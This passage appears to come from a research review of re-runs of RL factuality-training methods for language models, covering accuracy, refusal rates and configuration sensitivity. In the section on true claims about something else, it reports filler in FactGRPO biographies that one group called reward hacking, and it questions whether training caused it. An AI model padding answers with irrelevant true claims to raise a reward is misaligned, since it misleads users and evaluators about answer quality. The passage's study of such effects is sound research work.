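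After training on requests for long answers, the FactGRPO model attempted far more SimpleQA questions, and its wrong answers rose from 15% to 53% of the total. The supervised stage before RL had already produced this change, so the VeriScore reward did not cause it. Accuracy rose slightly, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the increase in wrong answers.

KnowRL had little room to help Llama 3.1 on SimpleQA by teaching it to refuse, because Llama 3.1 already declined 81% of the questions. KnowRL's original starting model declined 10% in the re-run.

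These null results are weaker evidence against the rewards than they appear. Where a method had a separate supervised stage, the RL or preference stage after it changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points and long-answer precision by less than three, neither significantly. FLAME's outputs even scored slightly lower on its own reward than the untrained model's. FLAME was also trained partly on Llama 2 70B's answers instead of the new model's own, although Lin and colleagues had designed it to avoid training on facts the model may not know. Each method had one training run, with a smaller budget than in its paper. The study therefore shows convincingly that the gains are fragile when models are retrained on a small budget, but it can't show that the rewards would fail at full scale.

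### True claims about something else

FactGRPO also rewards supported claims that don't answer the question, like the remarks about garden designers in the biography of Diego Suarez. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and described it as reward hacking.

The reward does leave room for padding answers with filler, since its relevance term is worth at most 0.1 and factual precision is worth up to almost 1. But there is little evidence that training taught the model to exploit this. Among the methods that wrote long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained filler, with FactGRPO at the bottom of that range. Judging by the average claim counts, the untrained model wrote about 1.4 filler claims per biography and FactGRPO about 1.1. On general factual instructions, the untrained model wrote about 4.0 per answer and FactGRPO about 4.4. The filler seems to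 come largely from the base model, and 400 training steps with a nearly flat reward did little to change it.

For every method that answered at length, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the general instructions. These drops are upper limits, because the two human annotators confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels on which they agreed with each other.

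The choice of evidence mattered more. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points, and FactGRPO moved from just below the untrained model to significantly above it. So even the finding that FactGRPO brought no gain in biography precision depends on which evidence is used to check the biographies.

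### The re-runs in the CorVer paper

Fan and colleagues tested FSPO, RLFH and KnowRL on closed-book questions with short answers. Average accuracy over their five test sets was as follows:

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 40.7% | 28.6% | 32.4% |
| FSPO | 33.5% | 44.4% | 29.3% | 34.6% |
| RLFH | 31.3% | 37.6% | 25.9% | 31.8% |
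| KnowRL | 24.8% | 36.2% | 20.8% | 30.5% |

Fan and colleagues ran these methods as competitors to their own, and acknowledge that the methods were designed for other goals. RLFH, for instance, trains a model to leave doubtful claims out of long answers. On a short question, the model can only leave out the answer itself, which scores zero. RLFH's lower accuracy on three of the four models therefore doesn't contradict the higher precision that Wen and colleagues reported.

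FSPO's original task was the closest to this one, since FSPO also rewards correct answers to questions that the model answers from memory. It was the only one of the three methods to improve every model, but the improvement depended on the settings. With the main settings that Li and Ng had reported, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.68%, against 40.70% with no training. Fan and colleagues reached 44.4% by raising the learning rate fivefold, strengthening the penalty for drift and sampling twice as many responses per question. They kept the better of these two configurations, which favored FSPO, a competing method. Neither run included the roughly 8,000 mathematics problems that Li and Ng had mixed in, so neither fully followed the original recipe.

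RLFH was even more sensitive to configuration. On Llama 3.2 3B, one configuration gave 24.8% and another 31.3%, a larger difference than between most of the methods.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the sentence-level reward, because the table compares each method with an untrained model. On Llama 3.2 3B, FSPO beat Fan and colleagues' run with only final-answer and format rewards by 0.9 points. Each method was run only once, with different learning rates and drift penalties, so a gap that small could easily come from the settings rather than from checking the reasoning sentence by sentence.
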